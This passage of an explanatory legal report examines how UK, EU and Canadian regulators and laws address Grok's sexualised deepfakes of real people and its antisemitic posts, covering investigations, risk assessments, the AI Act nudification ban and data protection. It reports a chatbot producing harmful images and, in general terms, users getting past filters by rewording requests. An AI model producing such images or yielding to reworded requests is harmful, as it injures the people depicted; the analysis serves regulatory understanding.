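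Extending the existing duties to chatbots would not be enough. Those duties aim to keep people from encountering illegal content, which makes sense when a stranger might come across a post. In a private chat, only the user who asked for an illegal picture sees it, and the person it harms is outside the conversation. The power in section 248 is wide enough to deal with this because it also covers using an AI service to commit an offence. The new regulations will have to require providers to stop their chatbots from generating illegal pictures, even for users who ask for them.

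### Ofcom's investigation from January to October

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, opened an investigation a week later, and sent X legally binding requests for information within a week of opening it. On 15 January, Ofcom called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" but continued the investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The UK's data protection regulator began a separate inquiry on 3 February.

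In February and March, Ofcom's researchers also carried out what Digital Policy Alert calls a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This was a better way to check X's promises than relying on the company's assurances, as Malaysia and Indonesia did when they restored access.

On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) reported in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* that the evidence had revealed a fault in X's age checks. In some circumstances, account holders who had not proved their age could still open pornography that X had age-gated. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. X fixed it after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about children's access to harmful content without making a finding on them, and it may return to them.

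Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that xAI also stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography in the Grok app, but that a VPN gets around the restriction. The Act clearly covered xAI's image tools only when they produced pornography, so Ofcom seems to have obtained a change from a company it had never formally investigated. The change does little for people whose photographs have been altered by users abroad.

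The remaining case concerns whether X met its duties on illegal content, including its handling of users' reports and complaints about it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had complied. According to Ofcom's case page, however, the regulator is still gathering evidence and examining whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law. If it finds such grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and give X a chance to respond before reaching a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

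Narrowing the case is defensible, since X had fixed the fault in its age checks and the illegal images are the more serious matter. But it also makes the outcome depend more on which of Grok's images were illegal. The many bikini images are harder to classify as illegal than the explicit ones, and the outsiders' counts did not separate legal images from illegal ones.

### What X agreed to do about hate

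X made a separate agreement with Ofcom about illegal hate and terrorist content. Ofcom (2026) announced on 15 May that X had committed to review UK users' reports of suspected cases within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, measured over three months. X also agreed to consult outside experts on its reporting systems, after some organisations said they had alerted it to many posts without learning whether it had acted. It will block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it finds that banned terrorist organisations run them. X will send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year.

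According to the first set of figures, which Ofcom discussed in its October update, X had met the speed targets. Ofcom planned to check the figures with its own tests. It was less satisfied with the results of the reviews, because it doubted that X's tools effectively removed illegal hate and terrorist content. Punto Informatico reported that the same material appeared to be returning to the platform, and that accounts differed on whether X had kept working with the experts.

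The targets measure how soon X looks at a report, not whether it makes the right decision. They also allow long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in six hours, it could take more than five days to review each of the rest and still meet both targets, because the average would be 24 hours. For a user who reports a threat, the figures that matter are how long the slowest reports take and how many illegal posts stay up after being reported.

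These targets would have had little effect on Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. xAI stopped the bot after about 16 hours, which is less than the average review time X has now promised. Faster moderators can remove a hateful post, but the chatbot will produce another within seconds unless someone fixes it. Some of Grok's worst claims might not be illegal in the UK, which has no specific offence of Holocaust denial.

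### Why Ofcom cannot act quickly

Indonesia blocked Grok less than two weeks after the editing button appeared, whereas Ofcom had not issued even a provisional notice more than nine months into its investigation. Part of the delay comes from the law. In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October, Oliver Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety work, explained that Ofcom can start the court process for a business disruption order only while a service is in continuing breach (Griffiths, 2026). A company that takes its site down or blocks British users is no longer in breach, and can easily return later.

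This rule gives X a strong incentive to make some change to Grok quickly. X restricted the @Grok account on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its case. To seek a block after that, Ofcom would have needed to show that the remaining safeguards still broke the law. It can fine X for an earlier breach, but a fine does not stop anything while the investigation continues.

Ofcom can seek interim orders in urgent cases, but Griffiths writes that they require nearly as much evidence as a full order. Ofcom must show that the company is probably breaking an enforceable requirement and that the harm is too serious to wait for the investigation to finish. He suggests letting Ofcom seek an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and the public faces a risk of serious harm. He also suggests making orders apply automatically to copies of a blocked site.

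Even with these changes, a court would still have to approve each order. Griffiths therefore raises the possibility of letting Ofcom itself order a company to take temporary measures in an emergency. For a case like Grok's, this would probably be the most useful reform. Ofcom could order X to switch off image editing for a few weeks without affecting the rest of the site, which would restrict far less lawful speech than a national block. But a regulator could also use this power against content that is merely controversial, so Parliament would need to limit it to a few serious offences and provide a quick appeal.

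Ofcom defends the slow process on grounds of free expression. It calls blocking "a significant regulatory intervention" and has said it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely. It also says a fair procedure makes its decisions more likely to "stick" if a company challenges them. The argument is sound for a final penalty but weaker for a temporary restriction on one feature, which a company can reverse in minutes if it wins.

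By October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 companies, but only two companies had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Most of the fined companies were small and based abroad. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily, and they are more likely to have British assets that a court can seize. The poor record is therefore weak evidence of whether X would pay. But under current law, Ofcom cannot seek a disruption order just because a company has ignored a fine.

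Companies can also resist when regulators gather evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, describes a court case over notices that Ofcom sent in February, demanding detailed figures on how many posts each platform had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. X called its notice the most burdensome it had received "from any regulator in any jurisdiction". Ofcom replied that it had narrowed the notices before they took effect and needed the figures to judge whether the law was working. The case concerns moderation in general, not the Grok investigation, but a victory for the companies could make it harder for Ofcom to learn how common any harmful output is, because an outsider has no other way to obtain most of these figures.

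### What the Digital Services Act asks X to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them. Article 34 requires such a platform to identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service and "its related systems". The platform must do this every year, and also before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 then requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, such as redesigning a feature or testing an algorithm.

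The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, and people's physical and mental well-being. The DSA is therefore broader than the British law, which for adults deals mainly with illegal content. If Grok makes a humiliating bikini picture that is just within the law, the European Commission can still ask whether X considered the effect on women before it offered the tool.

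A very large platform can't avoid the assessment by saying that it removes illegal posts on request, because the assessment covers the service as a whole. The assessment is useful because someone at the company has to think about a feature before millions of people have it. Its weakness is that the company writes it and decides what to include.

### X's three risk reports

X has produced three annual risk reports under the DSA. Vergnolle examined them for a forthcoming study and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that X could not legitimately read the law as allowing this omission. After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concluded that Grok is "either part of X's own service or a related system". In either case, Article 34 required X to assess it.

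Her argument is very strong for the two forms of Grok that work inside X: the tool in X's own interface and the @Grok account that posts in X's threads. It does not matter that xAI runs the account, because the duty covers risks in X's service and its related systems, not only in software that X owns.

The standalone app and website are more debatable. X could argue that they are another company's products and that people can use them without visiting X. But the website became difficult to describe as unrelated once the "Edit Image" button connected it to X. The answer matters for other providers too, because if such products aren't covered, a platform could put its riskiest features in a sister company and leave them out of its reports.

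X's omission is clearer in the later reports than in the first. The duty began in the summer of 2023, and xAI released Grok that November. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) dates Grok's deployment in X to 2024. If the first report covers the summer of 2023, X had no chatbot to assess. By 2025 X no longer had that excuse, because the @Grok account was already editing photographs in public.

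Vergnolle also criticises the reports for concentrating on age assurance and whether minors can use X. This overlooks children who have no account but whose photographs other people have posted, and age checks on users cannot protect those children from Grok. One report acknowledged that people who share CSAM work hard to evade controls, yet still described the risk as "managed".

Such an assessment can be wrong without being dishonest. X may have judged the risk from its experience with uploaded files, which it could check against lists of known images, and overlooked that a generator makes new images that aren't on those lists. But the purpose of assessing risk before deployment is to notice this kind of change.

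### Where the European proceedings stand

The Commission first formally questioned X about Grok in September 2025, when it sent a request for information that included questions about antisemitic content @Grok had posted that summer. A company must answer such a request accurately, but receiving one does not mean it has been accused of a breach.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X. It is examining how X handles the risks from Grok in general, and whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying Grok's functions. The announcement gives sexual images as its example of illegal content, but Article 34 applies to illegal content of every kind, so the Commission could pursue the same alleged failures over hateful material too. At the same time, the Commission extended an investigation from December 2023 into X's recommender systems, which choose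 the posts each user sees.

PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that X will have infringed Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) if the Commission proves its suspicions. Article 42 deals with transparency reports. Opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome, although the Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised". The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is helping with the case because X's European company is in Ireland.

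The Commission can end such a case by accepting binding promises from the company or by deciding that the company broke the law, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also impose interim measures while it investigates. The DSA sets no deadline for a decision, and the Commission had not reached one on Grok when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. Its earlier case against X opened in December 2023 and produced a first decision two years later, on only some of the issues. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come around early 2028.

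Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools, which took effect in the week she wrote, and prefers enforcing existing law. Her position is convincing for Grok inside X. Article 34 of the DSA already required X to examine the feature, and every large platform would learn from a prompt decision that it must do the same. But the DSA's risk duties do not apply to a small company that sells a private nudification app, so enforcing them would not address such apps.

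### The American objection

Vergnolle writes that European regulators face "intense pressure from the US administration" to scale back enforcement of the DSA. American officials argue that the law makes US companies censor speech, including speech by Americans, and that it singles out US firms. The dispute escalated in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people.

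Later that month, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had produced a few weeks after the bans. Such pressure can therefore affect the people who count harmful outputs as well as the officials who act on the counts.

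The American objection has some merit for political and hateful speech. A platform that applied the strictest European rule on Holocaust denial worldwide would remove posts that Americans have a right to make. The DSA's broader categories, such as negative effects on public debate, also give the Commission considerable discretion. The Commission could reduce the danger by requiring X to change only what people in the EU see.

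The objection is much weaker for the sexual images. CSAM is illegal in the United States too, and federal law there now requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. A finding that X should have assessed an image editor before launching it would not require anyone to suppress an opinion.

It is unclear whether American pressure has affected the Grok case. The Commission opened the case a month after the visa bans, which suggests that the bans did not deter it. A slow decision would prove little, since the earlier case against X was also slow.

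### The design, the image and the speed of removal

The two laws overlap, but a regulator can learn different things under each of them.

| What is at issue | Online Safety Act | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| The design of a feature on X | Whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before a significant change and took proportionate measures | Whether X assessed and reduced a wider set of risks, including some from lawful content |
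| A single image | Evidence of how well X's systems work | Evidence of a wider risk |
| The speed of removal | A duty to act swiftly, with a 48-hour limit for reported intimate images in the 2026 amendments | One possible way to reduce a risk, with no fixed number of hours |
| The standalone app | Age checks for pornography; other duties only for search results or content shared between users | Covered only if the app is a "related system" of X |

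The woman in the earlier example, whose photograph @Grok altered in a public thread, would get little direct help from either investigation. Ofcom and the Commission are examining whether X's systems were good enough, not whether the altered picture was illegal or what X owes her. She can report the picture to X, and other parts of the DSA require X to handle her report in a timely way.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act gives her a more definite remedy. Winston Taylor explains that platforms must take down a reported intimate image, and any identical copies, as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours at most. Because the duty covers copies, she doesn't have to find and report each one. Osborne Clarke adds that ministers can set up a register of such images, which platforms would have to keep off their services. But 48 hours is a long time for an image to stay on a public thread,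 and a slightly altered version may no longer count as identical.

Regulators can easily check whether a company met a removal deadline by comparing the time of a report with the time of removal. Design rules are harder to enforce because the company can dispute what it should have foreseen and which safeguards were proportionate. But only the design rules cover the decision to put an image editor beside every photograph on X, which made the December surge possible. X could have removed every reported picture within an hour while Grok posted thousands more.

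## What does the EU ban on AI-made intimate images require of providers?

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has regulated the tools that make sexual images of real people as well as the platforms that spread them. It bans anyone from offering an AI system in the EU if the system's purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If a system has another purpose but could foreseeably make such images, its provider must have adequate safeguards and correct misuse. The rule covers both standalone apps and chatbots inside X. It does not cover most bikini pictures, and enforcement had barely begun by early December.

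### Which images the ban covers

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU forbids outright. Regulation 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, adds two points to the list. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as defined in a 2011 EU directive.

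Much of the detail is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties on their own. According to recital 12, a depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body is credible, even if the scene is not. A lifelike fake nude of a politician on the moon would therefore count as realistic, but a cartoon would not. The depiction doesn't have to match the person's real appearance, which matters for nudification because the model has to invent what the clothes covered.

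Consent must be explicit and must concern the generated image. A woman who posted a nude photograph of herself has not thereby agreed to an AI-generated one. Under paragraph 1b, a tool may change the background or contrast of an existing intimate picture, as long as the edit doesn't expose more of the person or alter the sexual activity shown. Point (bb) contains no exception for consent and doesn't require an identifiable child, so realistic abuse images of an invented child can fall under it.

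Neither point covers antisemitic text, so Grok's July 2025 posts praising Hitler would not break the new rule if Grok posted them today. Written sexual role-play is probably outside the rule too, since text is unlikely to count as "similar material" to pictures and sound.

### The provider's test

Paragraph 1a sets out when a provider breaks the ban. A regulator looks first at the system's intended purpose, which under the AI Act depends on how the provider describes the system in its instructions, advertising and documentation. If the purpose is to make the forbidden material, the system is illegal whatever filters it has. A service may still make intimate images of consenting adults, but under recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

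For most chatbots, which have other purposes, the regulator asks whether such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", given the system's design, training, capabilities and the functions it offers to users. An output that nobody can obtain again does not meet this test. The outcome must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". Rewording a request is not a technical modification, so a provider can't excuse a failure by saying the user worded the request cleverly.

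If the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, the system is legal only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that someone has observed or reported. A provider with a good filter but no way to respond to complaints would not meet the requirement.

Recital 12 lists measures that could count, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, classifiers and limits on use. They are adequate under the recital if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is more lenient than the article's phrase, "reliably prevent". The difference will matter in practice because even at OpenAI, about one in 200 test prompts written to provoke sexual content still led to an unsafe picture. The recital's standard is therefore more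 workable, but it leaves regulators to decide how many failures to allow.

The word "demonstrably" also suggests that a provider should keep its test results, because it will find it hard to prove that its safeguards work if it cannot show how often they fail.

### Why providers now have to monitor

To meet the last part of the test, a provider has to find out about misuse before it can correct it. It therefore needs a way for people to report images, including people who have never used the service, and someone to act on the reports. It also needs records it can use to work out why its safeguards failed. Recital 12 lists abuse detection and procedures for handling notices among the possible safeguards. For providers that keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, it also lists following up and reporting cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

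The recital expects providers to correct both the outcome and any circumvention of their safeguards, so deleting a reported picture is not enough. When WIRED found sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June, xAI removed the links. Under the new rule, it would also have to find out how users had obtained such pictures and stop Grok from making more.

What counts as adequate can change while the service is running. Once a guide to evading a filter circulates, that method becomes known misuse, and the filter may no longer be adequate.

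The ban probably still applies after a chatbot's launch. People cannot report misuse of a system before anyone has used it, so the words about correction would have no effect if the ban covered only the launch. A provider could object, though weakly, that the ban applies to "placing on the market", which the AI Act defines as the first time a system becomes available in the EU. On that reading, a chatbot launched before December 2026 might escape the ban altogether.

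The phrase "observed or reported" is a more serious weakness, because a provider that never looks for misuse will observe very little. Regulators can address this by treating the absence of any abuse detection as a failure of the safeguards.

This goes further than the AI Act's general duty of post-market monitoring, which covers only high-risk systems. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. But the ban does not require providers to publish figures or report incidents to a regulator. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had called for continuous monitoring and reporting mechanisms, which the final recital mentions only as something safeguards "could include".

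### Four systems under the test

| System | Is the forbidden material its purpose? | Is that material foreseeable and reproducible? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nudification app | Yes | No need to ask | Illegal, unless it makes only images whose subjects have provably consented |
| General chatbot whose filter keeps failing | No | Yes | Illegal if the provider doesn't repair the fault |
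| Open-weight image model | Usually not | Depends on what it makes without significant modification | Depends on the safeguards built into the release |
| Tool that puts real people in bikinis | No | Only if it can also expose intimate parts | Outside the ban if it reliably goes no further |

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a nudification app that lets users sign up with only an email address, start with an ordinary portrait, and make the first few pictures for free. The person in the portrait is never involved. A checkbox for the user to confirm that person's consent would prove only that the user had ticked it. To operate lawfully, the service would have to get consent directly from the person pictured, for example by matching a live selfie to the portrait and asking them to approve the edit. Renaming the product an art tool would help the operator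 little, because undressing real people would still be a foreseeable outcome.

Suppose users discover that a general chatbot will undress people in images if the request calls the picture a medical study. A woman reports one of the results. The provider deletes it and suspends the account of the user who made it, but the same wording still works two weeks later. The provider has probably broken the ban, because the outcome is plainly reproducible, someone has reported it, and the provider has not corrected it.

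A first failure alone would not prove that the safeguards were inadequate, since adequate safeguards can still miss something. The law sets no number of permitted failures and no deadline for a repair. The most useful evidence will probably be a comparison with rival chatbots. If they refuse the same request, the provider can hardly claim that its own filter is state of the art. When Reuters made this comparison in January 2026, Grok's rivals refused requests that Grok usually granted. However, the reporters had not asked for nudity, so most of the pictures Grok made would probably fall outside the ban.

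The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 5. A developer that publishes only an open-weight image model could still argue that it has not offered an AI "system", and that the provider is whoever turns the model into an app. Recital 12 weakens this argument for at least some releases, because it mentions open-source distribution when discussing which corrections are reasonable.

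If the ban does apply, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. Retraining a model on pornography surely counts, and a person who then offers the altered version becomes its provider. Switching off a filter by changing one line of code surely doesn't, so a removable filter is a poor safeguard for an open-weight model, and the developer would do better to clean the training data. Correction is harder, since the developer can fix the next version and stop offering the old one but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. AlgorithmWatch had warned against harming open-source development through overregulation. The recital's concession to open releases largely meets that concern, but it also means that the ban will do little about copies people already have.

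Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people from the ban if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. An ordinary bikini picture meets both conditions, so the ban doesn't require safeguards for a tool that puts real people in bikinis and makes nothing worse. Consent is irrelevant under this ban for such pictures, even if the woman shown has publicly objected.

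Yet bikini pictures were a large part of what Grok produced in January 2026. The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. The recital mentions virtual try-on tools, which let shoppers see how clothes would look on them, and recital 14 justifies the ban as a limited restriction on free expression. Regulators can also recognise an exposed breast more consistently than humiliation. But the women in those pictures objected to strangers undressing them in public, and that harm does not depend on exactly how much skin the pictures show.

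The ban would still cover some of January's pictures. The definition includes exposed buttocks, so a thong bikini may be enough, and xAI's account of the abuse mentioned users who typed "floss". A transparent bikini like the one in CBS News's test could also reveal intimate parts. A provider that allows bikini edits of real people therefore has to reliably distinguish these variants from permitted ones across a huge number of requests. Refusing to undress anyone in a photograph is technically easier and legally safer.

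### When the user breaks the ban

A separate test applies to deployers, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. They break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator for ordinary work does not break the ban if the generator produces a nude by accident. A website that uses a well-protected generator to make fake nudes of actresses does break it, even if the generator's provider has done everything right.

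This test probably doesn't cover whoever runs the @Grok account. A company that lets its chatbot answer the public doesn't normally do so to make intimate images, whatever individual users ask for. The provider's test is therefore the important one for Grok. A man who nudifies a colleague's photograph for his own amusement isn't a deployer, so he falls under the criminal law rather than the ban.

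### Who enforces it, and how large the fines are

The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside a very large platform or search engine. Grok on X belongs to both groups. National authorities supervise the rest, which would include a nudification site running on someone else's model.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) predicts that Ireland's five-month-old AI Office will have a leading role in enforcing the ban, because Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland. But under the amended Article 75, the Commission handles cases about chatbots that those companies build on their own models. An Irish official who suspects a breach can ask the Commission to investigate, and the Commission must answer within four months.

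The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and order a company to preserve data. A preservation order would be valuable in a case like Grok's, where deleted posts and missing records made the harm hard to measure. The office can also accept binding promises, order changes, and ultimately take a system off the market. To enforce its decisions, it can impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

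A safeguard for companies may slow the Grok cases. Under Recital 32, officials can use information gathered under the Digital Services Act in an AI Act case, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. X could therefore make the AI Office ask again for evidence that the Commission already holds. The ban also doesn't apply to what Grok did before 2 December 2026.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Most companies face the higher of the two figures, while small and medium-sized ones face the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a large company, the 7% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A regulator can fine a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million at most €140,000. That may still exceed a year's profit, but the business can also close one site and open another.

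Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by NewsIreland.EU. The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) also found that most of the biggest sites were accessible from at least two EU countries, and noted that outsiders could not verify their safeguards. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who had been targeted by deepfakes, compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

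One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the prospect of a fine had not deterred these operators, who had known the date since July. The one site that appeared to be gone was subject to Estonian law. That fits the guess that operators European authorities can reach will comply sooner, though a single site is weak evidence.

The Commission is also putting pressure on the companies that lead users to these tools. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act. An app store can remove hundreds of apps at once and, unlike an anonymous site operator, responds to regulators' requests.

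The woman whose photograph @Grok altered can invoke the ban herself if the picture is explicit enough to fall under it. According to the Commission, individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and the AI Office has an online complaint form for the systems it supervises. Any fine the AI Office collects goes into the EU's budget. She would have to rely on national law for compensation, which recital 16 leaves untouched.

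### What the guidance still has to settle

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before the guidelines are final. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reminds the firms it advises that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new points, so providers can't rely on those either. The Commission describes the 2025 guidelines as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

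The most useful guidance would specify how often a safeguard may fail on a standard set of requests meant to provoke failures, and how many hours a provider has to repair a reported fault. Without these limits, cautious providers will refuse too much, and careless ones can argue that their failure rates were reasonable.

### Did the EU need a new rule?

The Commission's original proposal to revise the AI Act did not change the list of prohibited practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later additions to the list came from political groups in the European Parliament and from several governments. In comments that the Council of the EU collected, Ireland supported a ban on systems that enable CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, but Finland opposed adding prohibitions because they could delay the whole revision, which businesses needed before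 other parts of the AI Act took effect in August 2026. Finland's concern about timing was sensible, since the revision entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

Critics' deeper objection was that the EU already had laws against this abuse and should have used them. An article that iKNOW Politics reposted called the Grok scandal a crucial opportunity to test the existing framework, and Vergnolle likewise preferred enforcing the Digital Services Act. Supporters replied that the existing rules were too scattered for a provider to know what it must not build. Euronews (2026) reported that EU law had treated nudification mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and that no single law specifically prohibited it. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, spoke of "a big lack of legal certainty".

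For Grok inside X, the new rule might even do harm if it gives the Commission a reason to start again instead of finishing its current case. But the Digital Services Act's risk duties don't cover small nudification sites, so without a new rule, authorities would have had to rely on data protection and criminal law.

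## Does generating a fake image of someone break data protection law?

Data protection law controls what organisations may do with information about people, and it lets those people go to court themselves. It also applies to bikini pictures that fall outside the EU's new ban, because it doesn't depend on how much a picture reveals. In 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and a court in Amsterdam both concluded that sexual images made by Grok broke data protection law. British and Irish regulators opened inquiries, and a British member of Parliament, Jess Asato, sued xAI in London. Her case may decide whether a provider owes anything to the person in the picture, and xAI has two serious arguments against her claim.

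### How the law applies to a generated picture

The EU's data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so a photograph of a recognisable woman qualifies even without her name. Processing means almost anything someone does with the data, including copying, altering and publishing it. When a man asks @Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, xAI's system processes her data in all three of these ways.

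Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and a controller needs a lawful basis. The woman has not consented, so the provider's best alternative is "legitimate interests", which allows a necessary use unless the person's own interests outweigh it. That could justify removing a stranger from the background of a holiday picture, but it could hardly justify making a sexual picture of that stranger. The provider needs a lawful basis even though she posted the original publicly.

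The regulators and Asato rely on six articles between them:

| GDPR article | What it demands | What it means for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lawful, fair and transparent use of accurate data | Whether people could have expected this use of their photographs |
| 6 | A lawful basis | Whether any basis covers a sexual edit without consent |
| 9 | Extra justification, such as explicit consent, for sensitive data, including data about sex life | Whether a fake sexual image counts as sensitive data |
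| 21 | A right to object to some uses, including those based on legitimate interests | Whether a person can make xAI stop using her pictures |
| 25 | Safeguards built into the design, in proportion to the risk, the cost and the state of the art | Whether the filters were good enough at launch |
| 35 | A written assessment before any processing that is likely to be high-risk | Whether anyone assessed image editing in time |

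Article 25 requires appropriate safeguards, so one failure doesn't prove that xAI breached it. Generating the image may still breach Article 6, because xAI needs a lawful basis for each use of a person's data.

Data protection law does not cover every harmful output. A sexual image of an invented child may not contain anyone's personal data. Antisemitic claims about Jews in general don't concern an identifiable person, although Grok's false accusation against a woman it named Steinberg might. And if someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the developer never receives the photograph used to make the fake.

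### Canada's finding and its limits

In a finding published on 11 June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, held X Corp. and xAI each responsible for breaking PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, in two ways.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned that a fake image is personal information under PIPEDA because it appears to be about a specific person, even if what it shows is false. The companies needed express consent because sexual images are sensitive, people who post ordinary photographs don't expect them to be used this way, and the images can cause serious harm. The companies had no valid consent, and both acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining it.

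The companies also broke a rule that limits businesses to purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Commissioner accepted that they had a genuine interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that makes sexual images of people without their consent. He found that they could have built a safer tool at comparable cost. He recognised that checking consent might be impractical on a social network, but said that the companies could not rely on a difficulty they had created.

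The Commissioner also criticised the companies' response to the surge. The companies told him that the "Edit Image" button launched on 23 and 24 December, several days earlier than the press had reported, and that they knew about the sexual images by 28 December. They introduced the main technical restrictions on 8 January. X Corp. said in March that its measures had cut Grok's violations by about half, but did not give the original number.

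He recommended that the companies:

- suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that its safeguards worked;
- set up a formal process within six months for finding privacy risks in new products;
- pay for a yearly independent audit, with statistics on how well the safeguards work;
- prove within six months that they regularly look for sexual deepfakes that get past the safeguards;
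- report within three months on better warnings and risk assessments.

X Corp. and xAI disputed the finding and refused the suspension, but accepted the other four recommendations and promised quarterly reports with figures. The two six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026.

The companies faced no immediate legal consequence for refusing the suspension, the one measure that would have protected people at once. "I can't force them to do it", Dufresne said, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. Canada's Federal Court can make binding orders under PIPEDA, but only after a separate application. The promised audits and statistics may still provide the missing figures for xAI's standalone product.

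### The British and Irish inquiries

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), opened investigations on 3 February into X.AI LLC and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs X in Europe. The ICO is examining whether they used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok. It can order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

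*X marks the spot*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the data protection route "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" compared with Ofcom's separate investigation of X. A good reason to agree is that Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images in private, whereas data protection law applies whether or not the user shares the picture.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its inquiry on 17 February. The Commission leads supervision of XIUC for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and is examining whether the company complied with Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 of the GDPR. A breach of Article 5 or 6 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The maximum for a breach of Article 25 or 35 is half that.

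A breach of Article 35 may be the easiest of the four to prove. X Corp. did not extend its privacy assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026, so if XIUC relied on that document, it had no assessment of the new model when the surge began. Unlike the British inquiry, the Irish one names only XIUC, which weakens it because XIUC can argue that xAI, which operates the @Grok account, made the relevant decisions.

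When the ICO opened its case, it had not decided whether the companies had broken the law, and it must hear from them before it does. On 20 November, Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report, still described Grok as under investigation in several countries. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors about the risk in a company filing, which gave the Irish inquiry as an example of a case that could lead to "loss of access to certain markets".

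### Jess Asato's claim

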